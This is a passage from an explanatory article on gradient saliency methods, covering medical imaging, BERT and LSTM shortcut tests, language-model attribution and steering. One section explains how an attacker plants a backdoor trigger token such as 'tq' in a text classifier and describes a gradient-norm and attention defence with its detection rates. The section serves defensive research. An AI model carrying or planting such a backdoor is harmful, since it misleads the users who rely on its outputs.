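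*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals after all, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation in this situation. Chaszczewicz cautions more generally that results from data with a planted answer may not carry over to the data people want to understand. For example, a hospital tag is small, sharp and separate from the patient, while a real artefact may be spread over the whole scan. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before interpreting the real model, developers plant a known feature in similar data and check that their chosen method highlights it.

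### Agreement with expert annotations

Radiologists have marked the diseased area in many scans, and these marks are another possible answer key. But Jacovi and Goldberg object that answer keys written by people show what the network should have used, which may differ from what it did use. For example, if a network recognises pneumonia only by a hospital tag, a faithful map does not overlap the marked part of the lung.

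An overlap score therefore measures plausibility unless there is separate evidence that the network relies on the annotated area. That evidence could come from the label changes used by Zhou and colleagues, or from altering the annotated area and checking that the prediction changes, provided the alteration does not itself disrupt the network.

*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) compared maps for pneumonia classifiers with boxes around the affected areas. It also tested how the overlap changed when the weights or labels were random, and whether the maps were repeatable. Together these tests are more informative than overlap alone, because if a map still matched the boxes after randomisation, its score would not be due to the network's training.

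A study led from Massachusetts General Hospital, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), tested eight saliency techniques. All eight failed at least one of its criteria and performed worse than networks built to locate abnormalities. Five failed the weight-randomisation test on one data set but only two did on the other, so the result depended on the data as well as the method. Most were also less consistent across separately trained models than the localisation networks were.

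The study recommends using a detection or segmentation network when the goal is to find the abnormality. This is sensible because those networks, unlike classifiers, learn the location directly. But the comparison provides little evidence about whether the maps were faithful. Two classifiers with similar accuracy may rely on different parts of a scan, and their maps should then differ.

*When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for the medical-imaging conference MICCAI whose code ran on software from 2026, distinguishes between plausibility, faithfulness, localisation and clinical validity. It tests five methods, including the plain gradient, by planting artificial markers in chest X-rays. Its definition of faithfulness is weaker than the usual one because it requires only that a map change when the model or its behaviour changes.

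The tutorial's small classifier shows why clinical validity needs a separate check. It detected 98.7% of pneumonia cases in the test set but labelled about 31% of normal X-rays as pneumonia. Comparing its maps with a radiologist's markings on the pneumonia cases would not reveal these false positives, even if the two agreed perfectly.

### Do the maps help people?

A map could contain useful information that people fail to notice, so the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues also included a trial with 54 participants, who acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model.

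Participants who saw plain gradient maps gave a median rating of 4 to a normal model, 2 to one that relied on backgrounds and 1 to one trained with wrong labels. The maps may have contributed little to the lowest rating, since participants who rejected the model trained with wrong labels mostly cited its predictions, which were visibly wrong. For the model that relied on backgrounds, a majority said that the map didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. The maps apparently raised doubts about this model but didn't lead people to reject it consistently.

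The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants and included a group that saw no explanations. It tested SmoothGrad instead of the plain gradient, along with two methods that don't produce heat maps. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Without a warning, the median rating for a model with a spurious signal was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. With a warning, the median with SmoothGrad was still 3.

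Only the group that had received the warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses, so users don't have to work out what a bright area means, although they have to think of the right concept first.

Another way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict what it will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran experiments with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. How much each saliency method helped people understand the model varied widely between scenarios. The researchers conclude that people need other kinds of information about a model, because better scores for existing kinds of map are not enough.

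Two other studies reached similar conclusions. According to the 2020 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output for new images. The 2022 paper cites a large study by Nguyen and colleagues in which saliency maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

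## Gradient norms of tokens in text classifiers and language models

A text model replaces each token, a word or a fragment of a word, with a vector of learned numbers called an embedding. In the base version of BERT, an embedding has 768 numbers, so backpropagation gives 768 derivatives for every token. The usual way to turn them into one score is to take their L2 norm. This is the same step as combining the colour channels of a pixel, but with many more values.

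*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how much the choice of saliency method matters. For the same classifier and film review, the L2 norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient × input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling one.

### A three-token example

Suppose a classifier reads "hardly a masterpiece", each embedding has only two numbers, and a program differentiates the logit for "negative review":

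| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L2 norm | Mean of the gradient | Gradient × input, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hardly | (4, 3) | (3, −4) | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| masterpiece | (1, 2) | (0, −2) | 2 | −1 | −4 |

The gradient norm ranks "hardly" first, while gradient × input gives it 12 − 12 = 0 and ranks "a" first. Both rankings are correct, but for different changes to a word's vector. Moving the vector of "hardly" by 0.1 in the most effective direction, to (4.06, 2.92), raises the logit by about 0.5. Making the same vector 10% longer adds (0.4, 0.3) and changes the logit by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. Gradient × input also shows that "masterpiece" counts against the label, which the norm cannot do.

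The mean is the least useful of the three because the separate coordinates of an embedding have no fixed meaning. If we rotated the coordinates and adjusted the first layer to match, the network would behave exactly as before, but the gradient (3, −4) could become (5, 0). The L2 norm would still be 5, but the mean would change from −0.5 to 2.5.

### Moving a vector and swapping a word

A word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, because most points between two embeddings don't correspond to any token. The smallest real change to a text is to swap one token for another. The dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two tokens' embeddings gives a linear estimate of the swap's effect.

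If a word at (3, 5) replaces "hardly", the difference is (−1, 2) and the estimated change in the logit is −3 − 8 = −11. If the new word is at (8, 6), the difference is (4, 3) and the estimate is zero, although this word is more than twice as far away. The norm multiplied by the distance gives only an upper limit on the size of the estimated change, which is 11.2 for the first word and 25 for the second.

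The estimates are also less reliable for a word swap than for a tiny move, because the network may be far from linear over the distance between two words. They can still be useful. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) describes an earlier attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues that uses gradients to find the character substitutions most likely to fool a text classifier. That attack uses the signed derivative for each possible substitution, so its success does not show that the norm alone predicts the effect of a swap.

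### Planting shortcuts in text

Bastings and colleagues tested saliency methods by planting features that decide the label. They used three kinds of shortcut, all made from tokens that did not occur in the original data:

- Single token: one of two new tokens decides the label on its own.
- Token in context: the same two tokens decide the label, but only if a third token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both tokens, and whichever comes first decides the label.

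The researchers added each shortcut to three data sets: SST2, which has short extracts from film reviews, with 20 tokens on average; IMDB, which has whole reviews, about ten times as long; and Toxicity, which has Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. The added examples made each data set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that this token alone did not indicate the label.

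They trained BERT on each version, along with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one token at a time. These models correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts with a shortcut, while models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. The models therefore relied on the planted tokens, so the correct explanation is more certain here than in most tests on images. The results were very similar when the shortcut contradicted the sentiment of the text.

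Bastings and colleagues scored each ranking in two ways. Precision is the share of planted tokens found in the top place, or in the top two places for a two-token shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list you have to go to find all of them. If a method ranks the two tokens of a pair first and thirteenth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 13.

### Results for BERT and the LSTM

Each table cell gives the precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. The gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients rows use the logit. Integrated Gradients uses 100 steps, with BERT's mask token as the reference in the first case and a zero vector in the second. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

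| Model and method | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
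| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient, mean | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.60 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
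| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |
| LSTM, random ranking | 0.06 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.06 |

For BERT, the L2 norm found the planted tokens almost every time, with its lowest precision, 0.87, on the long IMDB reviews. The L1 norm did equally well. Taking the mean of the same derivatives never gave a precision above 0.46, so how the 768 values were combined mattered more than the choice between most of the methods. Bastings and colleagues believe this explains a poor result by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the mean, which ranked a planted SST2 token first only 12% to 13% of the time.

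On the LSTM, the norm was much weaker. Its precision for two-token shortcuts was close to 0.5 because it usually found one planted token and missed the other, which ranked between 11th and 50th on average. Gradient × input, which had failed on BERT, found all the single-token shortcuts on the LSTM. But it did worse than the norm on the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB, with a precision of 0.35 and a mean rank of 212, against 0.50 and 22 for the norm.

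Someone who had tested only the LSTM would therefore have recommended the wrong method for BERT. The figures come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.99 and 0.29 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Using the probability instead of the logit made no difference to the norm, because in a two-class model the two gradients differ only by a factor that is the same for every token.

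BERT's design may explain why gradient × input did so badly, although Bastings and colleagues do not discuss this. Right after looking up the embeddings, BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Gradient × input measures the effect of making a vector longer, which the rescaling almost entirely removes. The same rescaling would keep BERT's output nearly constant along a straight path from a zero vector. This fits their finding that Integrated Gradients with a zero reference had exactly the same precision as gradient × input in all nine cases, for both the logit and the probability.

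### Why the norm did better than on photographs

These results look surprising because gradient maps often missed planted features or highlighted the wrong areas in the tests on photographs. Bastings and colleagues suggest that residual connections make BERT's gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. Balduzzi and colleagues' work on random networks supports the idea, but residual connections can't be the whole explanation, since the ResNets used in the image tests have them too.

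Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Precision is perfect whenever the planted token ranks first, even if the other tokens together have most of the total saliency, while Zhou and colleagues scored their image maps by share of the total. A text also has far fewer candidates than a photograph. Each token's norm combines hundreds of derivatives, compared with three for a pixel, so random fluctuations in single derivatives affect it less.

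The norm's success also depends on the network, because it worked less well for the LSTM on the same texts. The evidence supports using the norm to look for short, word-based shortcuts in classifiers like BERT. It doesn't show that the norm describes everything such a classifier does with a sentence, and Bastings and colleagues point out that no list of token scores can show how tokens interact.

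### A shortcut in real reviews

The planted tokens were new to the models and completely determined the label, which real words rarely do. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) looked for shortcuts in ordinary IMDB reviews. At least 12% of these reviews contain a rating such as "3 out of 10", which gives away the label.

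They took 2,500 test reviews that BERT had classified as negative, kept the five tokens with the largest gradient norms in each, and used a clustering program to sort the reviews into five groups by these tokens. In one group, the top tokens were almost all digits and slashes. About 98% of the reviews in that group contained a rating, and the group included half of the 245 sampled reviews that contained one. Groups made from word statistics, without the model's gradients, did not separate these reviews, and Integrated Gradients also did poorly.

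In most of the ratings that the group missed, no more than one digit was among the top five tokens. This need not be an error, because the researchers found the 245 reviews by searching the text for ratings, and the classifier may have relied on other words in some of them. The method's strength is that nobody had to suspect in advance that the classifier used ratings, although a person still had to recognise what the digits meant.

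### Detecting backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker adds to a model during training. The model works normally until a text contains a trigger, such as the rare token "tq", and then it gives the label that the attacker chose. This is very close to a single-token shortcut. Das and colleagues use the gradient norm as part of a defence:

1. For each token, compute the L2 norm of the gradient of the predicted class's logit, and divide it by the average for the text.
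2. Add up the attention that the token receives, averaged over all of the model's attention heads, and subtract the average for the text.
3. Multiply the two numbers. The highest product in the text is its anomaly score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, change one or two characters of the most suspicious token and run the model again.

The threshold for BERT was the 95th percentile of the scores of clean texts, so the defence also alters about 5% of clean texts. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, needed a threshold at the 65th percentile, so the defence alters about 35% of clean texts.

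On BERT, the defence reduced the success rate of three attacks to zero on all three data sets, with little loss of accuracy on clean texts. It was less reliable on other models. One attack on DeBERTa still succeeded on 48.5% of the news texts in the test, compared with 3.9% under ONION, a simpler defence that deletes unlikely words.

Longer triggers were also detectable. With "the silver quill" as the trigger, the success rate on BERT fell from 100% to 1.2%. A single part of the phrase had the highest score, and altering it was enough to disable the trigger. To identify the whole phrase, a developer would need to look beyond the top-scoring token.

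The score multiplies the gradient norm by attention, so these results don't measure how well the gradient norm works alone. When Das and colleagues tested each part separately on the news data, the combination stopped more attacks than either one.

Other work uses gradients to classify whole documents instead of ranking their words. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is about detecting whether a model saw a document during training, and includes gradient-based methods among its comparisons. Failure on that task would not count against saliency maps, since a gradient could identify a document's important words equally well whether or not the model had trained on it.

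### Predicting the next token

A language model chooses the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so it has a logit for each of them instead of two or ten classes. To compute these logits, it multiplies the last vector it produces, y, by a set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use this structure to extend the gradient norm. They choose a direction v and define the influence of an input token as

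influence = L2 norm of the gradient of v · y with respect to the token's embedding

One backward pass gives the influence of every token. They propose three choices of v:

- Semantic Scope uses the weights of one possible next token. v · y is then that token's logit, so this is an ordinary gradient-norm map.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself and shows which inputs affect its length. A longer vector makes the model more confident. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, doubling the length of y doubles both, and the first token's probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88.
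- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the probabilities of all tokens the most.

Unlike Semantic Scope, Fisher Scope also avoids the logit-shift problem, because a quantity added to every logit cancels in the calculation of this direction.

In one example, the logit for "truthful" was most sensitive to the word "deceive" in the instructions. The link makes sense, but the norm doesn't show whether "deceive" raised or lowered the logit.

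Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. One task was to predict the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA), and the other was to predict the last word of an English translation from German (IWSLT). They replaced the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest scores by zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The table shows the fall for the three larger models, so higher is better:

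| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA / IWSLT | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA / IWSLT | Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA / IWSLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.20 | 0.29 / 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 / 0.61 | 1.39 / 1.12 | 1.50 / 1.34 |
| Gradient × input | 1.12 / 0.77 | 1.39 / 1.11 | 1.70 / 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope (gradient norm) | 1.16 / 0.78 | 1.34 / 1.01 | 1.78 / 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 / 0.76 | 1.55 / 1.20 | 1.78 / 0.99 |
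| Fisher Scope | 1.17 / 0.80 | 1.41 / 1.15 | 1.81 / 1.20 |

The plain gradient norm did far better than random in every case. It did better than gradient × input on both tasks with the two LLaMA models, and worse on both tasks with the two Qwen models. With the Gemma models, it did better on the stories and worse on the translations. The better of Fisher and Temperature Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, but the plain norm did not do as well.

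Liu and colleagues compute gradient × input by taking the norm of the products, whereas Bastings and colleagues tested the version that sums them. With the norm, positive and negative products cannot cancel, so "hardly" in the three-token example would score about 17 instead of 0. This may be one reason why the method did much better here than on BERT.

The replacement value matters for text, as it does for images. On the smallest Gemma model, replacing a story's top-ranked tokens with zeros lowered the score by 1.64 when tokens were ranked by gradient norm and by 0.42 when they were ranked at random. With a padding token instead of zeros, the drops were 0.80 and 0.63. Liu and colleagues also warn that the first tokens of a text can get high saliency scores because language models tend to direct a lot of attention to them, regardless of their meaning.

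### Choosing tokens for steering

Steering changes a model's internal values while it runs, to make good answers more likely, without retraining it. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, decide how to change these values by finding the input tokens that most favour a good answer over a bad one, and those that most favour the bad one. They tried several ways of finding the tokens on a Llama model and measured its accuracy on questions about truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text:

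| Questions | No steering | Random tokens | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 34.15% | 38.47% | 41.68% | 45.06% | 47.37% |
| Toxigen | 48.10% | 52.66% | 55.28% | 58.32% | 60.94% |
| FaithEval | 68.00% | 67.29% | 69.12% | 71.13% | 70.94% |
| Average | 50.08% | 52.81% | 55.36% | 58.17% | 59.75% |

Integrated Gradients beat the plain gradient on all three sets of questions, by more than 4 percentage points on average. Steering with randomly chosen tokens raised the average by 2.7 points, so some of each gain came from the steering procedure rather than the choice of tokens.

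We can probably learn little about the gradient norm from this comparison. The procedure needs to separate tokens that favour the good answer from those that favour the bad one, and a norm can't do this because it has no sign. Nguyen and colleagues sum the components of each token's vector for Integrated Gradients, but they do not say how they reduced the plain gradient to one number per token. If they summed its components too, the ranking was the same as for the mean, which did so badly on BERT.
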